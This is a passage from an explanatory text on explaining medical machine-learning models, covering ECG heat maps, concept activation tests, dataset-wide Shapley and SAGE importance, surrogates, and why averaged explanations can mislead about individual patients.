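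The right answer is also uncertain, because a network can measure a wave in one limb lead by using the others. Four of the six limb leads are calculated from the other two. The network might also use the R peak to locate the P wave, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. A method that works for a network that measures a wave may not work as well for one that diagnoses disease. Saliency was also one of the methods that failed the randomization test of Arends and colleagues, so the evidence for using it as the reference is rather narrow.

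### The patterns for four diseases

Wagner and colleagues combined saliency maps for each of four diseases and compared them with cardiologists' rules. Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the muscle in the heart's main pumping chamber. The two infarction labels refer to old heart attacks, not acute ones like the one the woman in the emergency department had.

| Disease | A rule that cardiologists use | Where both networks had the highest attributions |
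|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | The R peak in V5 and the S wave in V1 add up to more than 3.5 millivolts | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | The QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds and points mostly downward in V1 | The R peak in V1 |
| Old infarction of the lower wall | Long, deep Q waves in leads II, III and aVF | Q waves in aVL, II, aVF and III |
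| Old infarction of the front wall | No upward peak in V1 to V3 | V1 and V2, from the start of the QRS complex to the R peak |

The match is good, especially for the infarctions, where the maps highlight different leads for different walls of the heart. The shallow and deep networks also gave very similar maps, so the patterns are less likely to result from one network's design. However, both networks learned from the same data, and the researchers explained both with the same method.

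Some details fit the clinical rules less well. The rule for hypertrophy uses the S wave in V1 as much as the R peak in V5, yet the maps show little relevance for the S wave. Lead aVL is prominent for lower-wall infarction, although it is not part of the rule. This may not matter much, because aVL is a limb lead that the ECG machine calculates from the others. For left bundle branch block, the maps for both networks also show some relevance in the second half of the P wave, which is not part of the rule.

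Wagner and colleagues calculated how much relevance each part of the beat received, but judged agreement with the rules by reading the results. They list five rules for hypertrophy, and a map is more likely to match one of the five than a single rule chosen in advance. Gumpfer and colleagues had two cardiologists mark the relevant part of the beat for each condition, then calculated how much of the relevance fell inside it.

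Saliency maps also omit the direction of an effect, because they show only the size of the gradient. Bender and colleagues used integrated gradients, which can be positive or negative. They applied the method to a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They then averaged the explanations within three groups of 200 ECGs, from healthy people, patients with atrial fibrillation and patients with left bundle branch block.

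In left bundle branch block, the T wave typically points in the opposite direction from the QRS complex. This sign had only small positive relevance, and Bender and colleagues concluded that the network did not use it to detect the disease. In healthy people, however, a T wave pointing the normal way had strongly negative relevance, so the network had apparently learned to count it against the diagnosis. A visible P wave also counted against atrial fibrillation, in which P waves are absent. A map of only positive relevance, or only the size of the effect, would not have shown that these features counted against the diagnoses. The ECGs came from Chinese hospitals, and repeating the analysis on the German PTB-XL data gave similar results.

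### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Averaging helps with random errors in heat maps. We can think of each patient's map as the sum of three parts:

map = pattern the model uses + bias of the method + noise

Averaging explanations over 100 patients reduces the typical size of their noise to a tenth, if the noise is independent from patient to patient. Wagner and colleagues give this as a reason for using saliency maps, which are noisy for single patients. But a saliency map contains only absolute values, so its noise does not average out to zero. For example, errors of +1 and −1 average 0, while their absolute values average 1. Averaging therefore leaves an even background, and the pattern has to stand out above it.

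The bias, however, is the same in every patient, so averaging does not reduce it. Gumpfer and colleagues, for example, applied 13 explanation methods to ECG networks for four conditions and combined the results across all the patients each network had correctly identified. Relevance scores from integrated gradients correlated most strongly with the size of the voltage, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. Because this method multiplies gradients by the signal's distance from the reference, a stretch of ECG close to a flat reference line gets little relevance, even if a small change there would greatly affect the prediction.

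This matters most for ischemia, because voltages in the ST segment are low. Random numbers would put 38.1% of the relevance in that segment, but the version of LRP mentioned in the first section put only 4.6% there. For left and right bundle branch block, where the relevant region is the tall QRS complex, the same method put 93.9% and 97.0% of the relevance there, so it would look excellent if tested only on those conditions. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random numbers on at least one of the four conditions.

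More patients would not have helped, because a larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't correct a systematic error. Gumpfer and colleagues got better results by changing the formula to keep the sign of the voltage but ignore its size. With this change, LRP assigned 63.8% of its relevance to the ST segment, and all three methods that used the new formula beat random numbers on every condition.

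The plain gradient, which is the basis of saliency maps, put 32.8% of its relevance in that region, slightly less than random numbers did. This casts some doubt on Wagner and colleagues' choice of saliency maps, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Gumpfer and colleagues counted only positive relevance, while saliency maps include gradients of either sign. A network that ignores the ST segment would also score low, but that cannot explain why two methods gave such different results for the same network and patients.

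### Testing whether a model uses a concept

A heat map, combined or not, can highlight the QRS complex but cannot show that the network uses its width. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method published by Kim and colleagues in 2018, addresses this by starting with a concept that doctors already use. For a wide QRS complex and left bundle branch block, it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect ECGs in which the QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds, and a random set in which it does not.
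2. They run both sets through the trained network and record the activations in one of its hidden layers, which are the numbers that this layer passes on to the next.
3. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing toward the wide complexes, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each patient with left bundle branch block, they calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise or lower the network's output for the disease.

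The TCAV score is the share of patients for whom the output would rise:

TCAV = (number of patients with S(x) > 0) / (number of patients with the disease)

S(x) is the slope of the output in the direction of the concept for patient x. If the slope is positive for 92 of 100 patients, the score is 0.92. A score near 1 means that the concept counts toward the diagnosis, a score near 0 means that it counts against the diagnosis, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent direction.

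ECGs suit this method well because software can measure most of the features in cardiologists' rules, so researchers can easily collect examples. Wagner and colleagues tested a wide QRS complex, the voltage rule for hypertrophy, and a set of rules about abnormal Q waves. They also tested age over 75 and female sex. The networks did not receive age or sex as inputs, so they could use them only through their effects on the ECG.

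To avoid chance findings, they trained each network design ten times and calculated ten concept vectors for each trained network, giving 100 scores for each combination of concept, layer and disease. They counted a concept as consistently used only if the linear classifier was over 70% accurate, the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25, and that range did not include 0.5.

All three medical concepts met these conditions for their own diseases, in every layer shown and in both designs. A wide QRS complex and abnormal Q waves also counted as evidence against a normal ECG. The voltage rule for hypertrophy did not do so consistently, which makes sense because many healthy people meet it.

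The results for age and sex were less uniform. In the deep network, age over 75 counted toward all the diseases studied, but only in two layers. In the shallow network, it counted against a normal ECG and toward hypertrophy and both infarctions, in one layer. Female sex counted toward a normal ECG in both networks, which may be at least partly because women in the dataset have normal ECGs more often than men. In the shallow network, female sex also counted against lower-wall infarction. A hospital would want to know this before using such a network, since a woman might get a lower score than a man with the same signs of infarction. The TCAV result cannot establish that this happens, but the hospital could use it to decide what to test.

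TCAV's results require caution, as an experiment by Schrouff and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell whether a bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and the color was unrelated to the answer. The network was right on every test image, yet TCAV found a significant effect of color in two of its three layers. The network's activations contained information about color even though its answers did not depend on it.

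The score counts only the direction of each slope, which makes such errors possible. If the slope is barely above zero in 95 of 100 patients, the score is 0.95, the same as if the slope were steep in all 95. Wagner and colleagues set conditions that test whether the direction is consistent, but not whether the effect is large. They also chose, for each disease, the rule that agreed best with the disease labels in the dataset. A network that recognizes the disease by some related sign could well score highly on that rule too.

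Schrouff and colleagues propose a measure that takes into account the size of a concept's effect. In one version, they remove the concept from the network's activations, calculate how much the output changes, and average the changes over many cases. This distinguished relevant from irrelevant concepts better than TCAV in their tests on artificial images with known answers. Applying the measure to the ECG results for age and sex would be a useful next step.

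### Which patients go into the average?

A combined explanation also depends on whose explanations it combines. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with left bundle branch block. The model reports the disease in 110 people and is right about 90 of them, so it misses 10 patients and raises 20 false alarms. A researcher could average the explanations of four different groups:

- The 100 patients who have the disease. The average describes how the model responds to the disease, including when it misses it.
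- The 110 people for whom the model reports the disease. The average describes what leads the model to report it, including when it is wrong.
- The 90 patients whom the model correctly identifies. The average describes what the model relies on when it is right.
- The 50 people with the highest scores. The average describes the model's most confident predictions, which are probably the clearest cases.

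All four could appear in a paper as "the pattern for left bundle branch block". Bender and colleagues selected patients by their true diagnosis, so their 200 patients with atrial fibrillation include 16 whom the network missed. In some of these 16, relevance was concentrated on artifacts, such as noise or a drifting baseline. For one of them, the network gave atrial fibrillation a probability of only about 0.008, and the relevance clustered around an artifact in lead V1. Sixteen of 200 patients have little effect on an average, so the researchers found the artifacts by looking at individual maps.

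Wagner and colleagues used the 100 highest-scoring recordings because these express the model's patterns most clearly. That is reasonable for finding out what the model has learned, but it leaves out patients the model missed or classified with low confidence. Even if we count only recordings with no other main type of diagnosis, PTB-XL contains 702 with front-wall infarctions and 1,250 with lower-wall infarctions, so 100 is a small part of either group. A pattern that matches the textbook in the clearest cases may not hold for the others. The paper's TCAV scores cover the patients in the class, so its maps and concept tests describe different groups.

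Gumpfer and colleagues used only correct positive predictions, as did Schrouff and colleagues in their comparison of concept measures. This helps when comparing explanation methods, because it keeps the model's mistakes from being confused with the method's. But it is a serious limitation when auditing a model, because an auditor most needs to understand the model's mistakes.

Selecting patients by prediction also means choosing a threshold. In the network that Bender and colleagues studied, the threshold is a probability of 0.39 for atrial fibrillation but only 0.05 for left bundle branch block. Nine of the 16 missed patients had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.39, so a lower threshold would have moved them into the group with positive predictions without any change to the network.

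Selecting patients by true diagnosis relies on the labels being correct. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes an ECG that is labelled normal in PTB-XL but for which the network predicted changes in the ST segment and T wave. Clinical review found signs of an earlier heart attack, so the label was wrong. An average over ECGs labelled normal would have included it.

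### When positions do not line up

Some types of image line up fairly well without a reference point like the ECG's R peak. Chest X-rays show the heart and lungs in roughly the same place in every patient, and *Attri-Net* uses this. It describes a classifier that produces a separate map for each disease as part of making its prediction.

For each disease, one network draws a map of changes that would make the X-ray look like one from a person without the disease. A second network tries to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones, which forces the first to make realistic changes. An enlarged heart, for example, requires large changes around the heart's outline, while a normal heart should need almost none. The result is a counterfactual specific to one disease. The classifier then shrinks the map to a grid of 10 by 10 numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results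 to get the prediction:

probability = σ( Σ weight × value in the shrunken map )

The function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the software also learns an average map for X-rays with the disease and another for X-rays without it. These averages and the weights form the disease-level explanation. On the CheXpert dataset, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.873, almost the same as a standard network's 0.875.

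To test the average maps, the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, creating a tag that a network could use as a shortcut. The tag was clearly visible in the average map for enlarged hearts, and the brightest 10% of the map covered 74.7% of the tag's pixels. After the researchers trained the classifier to stay within the central part of the image, that share fell to 0.2%. The tag also appeared faintly in the map for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not used edema to choose which X-rays to tag. They suggest that the two conditions are correlated. If so, a map for one disease can contain traces of another that often accompanies it.

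This is good evidence that an average map can reveal a shortcut, but the test was easy. The tag's text stayed legible in the average because it was in the same place each time. A tag whose position varied, or a tube crossing the chest at a different angle in each patient, would leave a much fainter trace. Removing the shortcut also required knowing where it was.

The prediction follows directly from the map, so the last step is transparent. But the network that draws the map is as complex as any other, and nothing explains why it changes one region and not another. On CheXpert, only about 21% of the highlighted evidence fell inside the areas that experts had marked as diseased. Training with examples of marked areas raised this to 40% but lowered the AUROC to 0.848. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) suggest in an earlier version of the work, *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification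 Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, that the highlights outside the marked areas may be effects correlated with the disease that the experts were not asked to mark. The highlights could also be shortcuts, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

*Attri-Net* expects its method to be easier to apply where anatomy is relatively fixed, as in chest X-rays. In a tissue slide, cells can be anywhere, so an average over positions would mean very little. One alternative is to use prototypes, which are typical examples of a class that the model learns during training and compares with new cases. A prototype can show a pathologist a typical tumor even though tumors appear in different places on different slides. *Attri-Net* also mentions a method that adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly, so that users can also see the exceptions. According to the same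 paper, models based on prototypes or concepts tend to be difficult to train and have many settings to choose.

Boubekki and colleagues group the network's internal activity instead of averaging heat maps. They record the activations of the network's last three blocks at each moment of an ECG, and a clustering algorithm uses them to sort the moments into 20 groups. Some groups occur mostly at the start of the T wave, for example, and others around the QRS complex. They then calculate what proportion of each ECG belongs to each group and how these proportions vary with the predicted disease. The ECGs do not need to line up, because the proportions do not depend on where in the recording each group occurs.

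The proportions retain much of the information the network uses. A simple classifier that received only these 20 numbers per ECG matched the network's predictions with 93% accuracy, compared with 79% for one that received the raw signal. This does not prove that the network itself adds up proportions.

The results also depend heavily on how a disease is defined. For the broad category of conduction disturbance, the groups were fragmented and uncertain around the QRS complex. Boubekki and colleagues attribute this to the category's mix of left and right bundle branch blocks with several other faults that look quite different on an ECG. An average over such a category may not describe any of the diseases in it. Even a narrower label can cover distinct types, as Wagner and colleagues found when they grouped the maps of patients with one kind of infarction.

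### From a disease to a patient

If combined maps and concept tests both point to a wide QRS complex, a cardiologist can reasonably conclude that the model's usual evidence for left bundle branch block matches the diagnostic criteria. As with a single patient's heat map, a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that if every method highlights the same region outside the guidelines, their test cannot show whether the model uses a shortcut or the methods share a bias.

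A pattern for a disease does not show how the model judged a particular patient. The average map that Bender and colleagues produced for atrial fibrillation looked medically sensible, and their network correctly gave one patient with the condition a probability of about 0.90. But in that patient's own map, the relevance was concentrated on an artifact in lead V1. A doctor who knew only the disease-level pattern would have assumed that the network had recognized the usual signs.

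## What does a summary over a whole dataset show?

A committee deciding whether to use a risk model throughout a hospital needs a summary of how the model behaves over all the patients it will score. Health records, unlike ECGs, need no alignment, so the harder choice is what to measure. Some summaries measure how much a feature moves the predictions, and others measure how much it improves their accuracy. The two kinds of summary can rank the same features differently.

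### How much a feature moves the predictions

The most common summary is the mean absolute Shapley value. Software calculates every patient's Shapley values, drops the minus signs and averages the results for each feature:

importance of feature j = (1/n) × Σ |φ(i, j)|

Here φ(i, j) is the attribution of feature j for patient i, and n is the number of patients. If the attributions kept their signs, a feature that adds 10 points for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the other half would get an importance of zero.

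Suppose the toy infection model scores a general ward of 100 patients. Sixty are 75 or younger with normal lactate, 25 are over 75 with normal lactate, 10 are 75 or younger with high lactate, and 5 are over 75 with high lactate. The reference is again a younger patient with normal lactate. Lactate gets 15 points in the 10 younger patients with high lactate and 25 in the 5 older ones, for an average of 2.75 over the ward. Age gets 5 points in the 25 older patients with normal lactate and 15 in the 5 with high lactate, for an average of 2. A bar chart of these averages would therefore put lactate first.

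Such an average cannot distinguish a small effect in everyone from a large effect in a few people. A feature that adds 0.1 points for every patient and one that adds 10 points for one patient in a hundred both average 0.1. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such averages hide. It uses 79 features for 14,407 people who were examined in a US health survey between 1971 and 1974, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992. The model combines thousands of small decision trees to predict the risk of death over about twenty years, and the paper's software calculates exact Shapley values for such models quickly enough to explain the prediction for everyone in the dataset.

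They displayed the results as a bar chart of mean absolute values and as a beeswarm plot. A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per person in each row. The dot's horizontal position shows how much the feature raised or lowered that person's prediction, and its color shows whether their value for that feature was high or low. Dots that would overlap pile up, so a row is thicker where many people have similar attributions.

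The beeswarm plot shows that being male raised the predicted risk, which the bar chart cannot show because its bars don't indicate direction. For many medical tests, most of the dots lie near zero and a long, thin tail stretches to the right, so the rare large effects all raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues observe that an abnormal measurement can mean an unusually early death in many ways, but there are few ways to live unusually long. These tests rank low on average but greatly raise the predicted risk for a few people. A developer who simplified the model by deleting the features with the shortest bars could remove the test that identifies one of those people.

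The beeswarm plot has weaknesses too. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the majority's dots can hide those of a small but clinically important group. The colors also lack clinical context, since they show only whether a value is high or low compared with the rest of the dataset.

### The same blood pressure at different ages

To see how the effect of a feature changes with its value, Lundberg and colleagues plotted each person's systolic blood pressure against its Shapley value. Predicted risk began to rise at a certain pressure, consistent with the medical literature. But the Shapley values varied among people with the same blood pressure. A pressure of 180, for example, raised the predicted risk more for younger people in the survey than for older ones. A single number for the importance of blood pressure would combine these different effects.

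They also split each attribution into a main effect and interactions with other features. The gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about age 60. They think heart disease in men may explain this, which is plausible, but the model contains no evidence about the cause.

Their second model used 333 features from 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease to predict whether their kidneys would fail within four years. Predicted risk started to rise at a systolic pressure of about 125. Here the vertical spread seemed to come partly from blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. A high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea nitrogen was high. Each dot in these plots is one of 10,745 visits, so a patient who came often counts several times.

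A partial dependence plot is a simpler way to show the effect of a feature. The software sets the feature to the same value for every patient, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the predictions:

PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ f(x, other features of patient i)

It repeats this for a range of values of x to draw a curve. On the toy ward, 30 of the 100 patients are over 75. If all 100 had high lactate, the average prediction would be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 45 = 27.5%. If all had normal lactate, it would be 6.5%. The plot therefore shows a rise of 21 points, although the rise is 15 points for every younger patient and 35 for every older one.

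Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this by drawing one line per patient. In the heart disease data of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average curve for ST depression during exercise (a sign of poor blood supply to the heart) rises steeply beyond 2 millimeters and levels off at a predicted probability of about 0.7. Some patients' lines only rise, and others are U-shaped. Lines that cross or spread apart indicate that the effect depends on other features, though overfitting or noise can produce the same pattern.

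Both plots can also include patients who could hardly exist, as some Shapley calculations do, so parts of the curves may be meaningless.

### How much a feature helps the model to be right

None of the summaries so far uses the patients' actual outcomes. They would look the same if the model's predictions were badly wrong.

Suppose developers add weekend admission to the toy model, and it raises the predicted risk by 10 points for the 30 of 100 patients who arrive on a weekend. Its mean absolute Shapley value is 3, so it now ranks above lactate. Suppose also that weekend patients at this hospital are no sicker and no more likely to die than other patients. Removing the most influential feature would then make the predictions more accurate.

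Permutation importance would show this. The software shuffles one column, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and measures how much accuracy falls. Shuffling the weekend column would make no difference on average, while shuffling lactate would make the predictions worse. The method is quick and works with any model, but it can understate the importance of features that carry the same information. If creatinine and urea both reflect kidney function, the model can still partly rely on one after the software shuffles the other.

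Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, address this with a method called SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance). It applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy instead of its prediction for one patient. The value of a set of features S is the amount by which knowing them reduces the model's error:

v(S) = average error with no features − average error with the features in S

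Suppose knowing creatinine or urea alone reduces the error by 8 units, and knowing both reduces it by 10. Each test is worth 8 if we judge it by itself, but only 2 if we judge it by how much the error rises without it. SAGE averages each test's contribution over the two orders in which the tests can be added, so each gets (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, and the two values add up to the total reduction of 10.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of subsets of features and checking whether the total importance of each subset correlated with its model's performance. On data for classifying types of breast cancer from gene activity, the correlation was 0.86 for SAGE, 0.86 for permutation importance and 0.87 for judging each gene alone, so both simpler methods did just as well on this dataset. Leaving out one gene at a time gave a correlation of −0.04, presumably because other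 genes could replace almost any single one.

SAGE can also help find errors in the data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month number by one in a bank's marketing records, the SAGE value for the month fell sharply. A hospital could have a similar problem if its laboratory switched creatinine from milligrams per deciliter to micromoles per liter without anyone updating the model. Every creatinine value would rise about 88-fold, which would raise everyone's predicted risk and make creatinine contribute much less to the model's accuracy.

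However, like some patient-level Shapley values, SAGE can give credit to features the model ignores if they are correlated with features it uses. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), most features therefore get some importance, and the list becomes too long to be useful. Covert and colleagues consider this property desirable in some cases. Their software mostly avoids it by filling in missing features without regard to the known ones, but this brings back the problem of impossible patients.

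*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that SAGE scores don't necessarily show which features to keep, either. In the example, creatinine and urea each scored 5, but a hospital that stopped measuring one of them would lose only 2 units of accuracy.

### Confidence about a population and about one person

A hospital may also want to know which measurements are worth collecting, whatever model it uses. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) for this purpose. SPVIM is the average amount a feature would add to the accuracy of the best possible model for the population. That model is unknown, so Williamson and Feng estimate SPVIM by training models on randomly chosen sets of features, testing each on patients it was not trained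 on, and fitting Shapley values to the results.

The researchers applied SPVIM to 4,000 intensive care records, with 37 features and death in the hospital as the outcome. The 37 features can form about 137 billion subsets, but the method needed models for only 119 of them. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, ranked as the most important feature. They ran the whole analysis with boosted trees and again with neural networks, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM, 0.37 for mean absolute Shapley values and 0.39 for a summary of LIME explanations. This means the two rankings put roughly 85% of feature pairs in the same order with SPVIM, and just under 70% with the other two methods.

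Williamson and Feng conclude that the usual summaries are poor substitutes for population importance, but these summaries may still describe a model well. As with the ECG networks, equally accurate models may rely on different features, and an auditor examining one model needs to know which features it uses. SPVIM averages out these differences by design.

SPVIM also gives confidence intervals, which were quite wide even with 4,000 records. It can do so because a feature's importance in a population is an average, and every additional patient provides more information about it. Four times as many patients make the interval about half as wide. Measuring how much one man's lactate would contribute to the best possible prediction for him requires the true risk of people who share all 37 of his values. The database probably contains nobody else like that, and his own death or survival is only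 one observation. Williamson and Feng therefore write that valid inference for one individual "appears difficult, if not impossible".

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides the first confidence intervals for the mean absolute Shapley value in a population. It also cites a method that gives an interval for one combination of patient values. That method needs more data for the same precision and assumes that importance changes smoothly between similar patients. A doctor might most want an interval for patients with rare combinations of values, but these patients have few others similar to them.

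This uncertainty concerns the real relation between features and outcomes. One can know exactly what a model computed for a given patient, as with the tree software of Lundberg and colleagues. A feature's importance across patients is an intermediate case. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that one can test it by treating the attributions of many new patients as a sample, but the result holds only for the model as trained. A vendor could therefore honestly report a narrow interval for a feature that would rank lower after the next retraining.

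### A simple copy of the model

Developers can also summarize a whole model with a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate it. For example, they might fit a small decision tree to a neural network's predictions for thousands of patients. The tree learns to reproduce the network's predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than the patients' outcomes.

In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) judge surrogates by fidelity, which is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the original model, and coverage, which is the share of patients it applies to. They used data on screening for Parkinson's disease and on the physical activity of older patients. When the model had to choose among several classes, existing surrogates for the whole dataset reached a fidelity of only 70%, so for 30 patients in 100, a doctor reading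 the surrogate would see the logic behind an answer the model did not give.

Li and colleagues reached 90% by combining simple models that each cover a group of similar patients. But the combination covered only 40–50% of patients and offered no explanation for the rest. It is probably wise to check both figures before reading a surrogate.

Even perfect fidelity would not prove that the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. A tree that branches on bicarbonate can imitate a network that uses lactate if the two measurements usually change together. Simple models can also give weight to features that play no role in the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the relation was even moderately curved, a linear model began to use irrelevant features to compensate for the curve it could not represent.

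### Why asthma lowered the predicted risk

The asthma example from the first section comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care.

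The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a type of model that people can read in full:

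log-odds of death = baseline + Σ f(one feature) + Σ f(two features together)

The model has 46 terms for single features, each shown as a curve, and 10 for pairs of features, each shown as a heat map, so a doctor can inspect the entire model in 56 pictures. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy here.

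The asthma term again lowered the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart rate curve revealed a different problem. The database recorded zero when the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, which was the case for 91% of patients. An importance ranking would not have exposed either problem, because it shows only the size of each feature's effect. A beeswarm plot also shows the direction, so it could have exposed the asthma problem if somebody had checked that row.

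The example also shows why importance is not causation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 20% would die if the hospital sent them home, and 11% of other patients die. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients who get intensive care, like those in the data. If a hospital took this to mean that asthma patients are at low risk and sent them home, their risk would rise to 20%. The data contain little information about that risk, because few asthma patients were sent home.

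Measuring importance more carefully would not have helped. Shuffling the asthma column would make the predictions worse, and SAGE and SPVIM would also assign importance to asthma, because it does predict survival under the care that patients received. Correcting the model could even lower its measured accuracy, since the test patients got the same care. Based on medical knowledge, Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also warn against reading their other curves as causal. For example, risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirement affects insurance and access to care, but they cannot rule out overfitting or an unmeasured factor.

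Some clinical papers are equally careful. *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States*, a study of intensive care patients, states that its Shapley values are not evidence of causality or physiological mechanisms. Other papers draw conclusions that may be true but that Shapley values cannot establish. *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, for example, cites the importance of the injected substance to support calling the substance a "modifiable and predictable driver of treatment success".

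### The same model in another hospital

A summary describes a model and a dataset together, so it can change even if the model does not. Suppose the toy model also scores a geriatric ward. As on the general ward, 15 of the 100 patients have high lactate:

| | General ward | Geriatric ward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60 patients | 15 patients |
| Over 75 only | 25 patients | 70 patients |
| High lactate only | 10 patients | 5 patients |
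| Both | 5 patients | 10 patients |
| Mean absolute value for lactate | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Mean absolute value for age | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Lactate ranks first on the general ward and age ranks first on the geriatric ward, although the formula and the reference patient are the same.

If each hospital trains its own version, the formula changes as well. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a model at one US health system, tested it at six others, and compared it with versions retrained at each site. According to the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, the transported model often performed worse, and the larger drops in performance generally occurred where feature importance differed markedly. A change in the ranking of features is therefore a useful warning,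 though it can also occur when nothing is wrong, as in the toy wards.

The features that most influence predictions can differ even between closely related hospitals. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* explains predictions of which form of breathing support would benefit a patient more. At one University of California hospital, the most influential features included the severity of illness and recent anesthesia. At another, laboratory results and signs of organ dysfunction were more prominent.

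A feature ranking that stays the same across hospitals is limited evidence that a model generalizes. In the study of myofascial pain, how far patients could open their mouths before treatment was the top feature at both the original hospital and the external sites. The paper calls this a strong indicator that the predictor generalizes. But mean absolute Shapley values are calculated without outcomes, so a model whose predictions depend heavily on mouth opening will tend to rank it highly at any site, including those where the predictions are wrong. Accuracy at the new sites, or a measure based on accuracy, would be better evidence.

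Rankings can also show that a model depends on a particular period. In *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025) trained a model on stays at a hospital in Southampton, England, to predict how much care patients would need after discharge. The year of admission was among the important features. The researchers attribute this to hospital policy and the disruption caused by Covid-19, and found that the mix of discharges had shifted around March 2022. A model built from decision trees, like this one, treats every later year like the last year in its training data. The hospital would have to retrain it as policies change, as the researchers recommend.

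### Choosing and questioning a model

Dataset-level summaries are most useful before a hospital starts using a model and whenever it audits one. If two models are equally accurate, it is reasonable to prefer the one that relies on vital signs over the one that relies on the year of admission, because the first is more likely to keep working. A summary can also give a hospital specific questions for a vendor:

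- Which patients does the summary describe, and what does it look like for ours?
- Does the ranking measure influence on the predictions or contribution to accuracy?
- Do any of the top features record what staff did, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and could the model have learned the effect of treatment from them?
- How does the software record a measurement that nobody took?
- How much does the ranking change when you retrain the model?

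The answers can justify rejecting a model, correcting it or testing it further. Even if the ranking is sensible, a hospital needs evidence that the model's predictions are accurate for its own patients before using it.

The summary also cannot justify a particular treatment for one patient. Caruana and colleagues built a second readable model, with almost 4,000 features, to predict hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge. Its most predictive terms count recent visits to the hospital. These terms explain one patient's predicted probability of 93% well, since that patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year. A second patient had the same probability, but the six terms that contributed most were all drugs, mainly for cancer and the side effects of its treatment. A doctor who knew only the overall ranking would look for frequent admissions and miss the cancer. The drugs raise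 the predicted risk, but that is not a reason to stop the chemotherapy.

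## Why can an average explanation be wrong about individual patients?

The model's overall ranking was calculated correctly, but it did not fit the cancer patient in the readmission example. An average over a thousand patients can be accurate without describing any one of them. This can happen in several ways, and a plot that shows one may not show another.

### Dilution

Suppose a model predicts serious bleeding after surgery for 1,000 patients. Taking a blood thinner raises the predicted risk by 0.30, or 30 percentage points, for the 50 patients who take it and changes nothing for the other 950. Its average effect is 50 × 0.30 / 1,000 = 0.015. The length of the operation changes every patient's prediction by 0.02, so it ranks above the blood thinner on average. But for the 50 patients who take the blood thinner, the drug changes the prediction 15 times as much as the length of the operation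 does.

The ranking depends on how common the drug is. If 67 patients took the drug instead of 50, it would move ahead, even though the model would treat each of them exactly as before.

*Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports a real example from a logistic regression on MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients. Creatinine ranked 14th of 21 variables by mean absolute Shapley value, but high creatinine could strongly affect an individual patient's prediction.

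### Cancellation

Suppose that giving a drug raises the predicted risk by 0.10 in half of the patients and lowers it by 0.10 in the other half. The mean effect is zero and the mean absolute effect is 0.10. A bar chart of mean absolute effects shows that the drug matters, but a partial dependence curve is flat and suggests that it does not.

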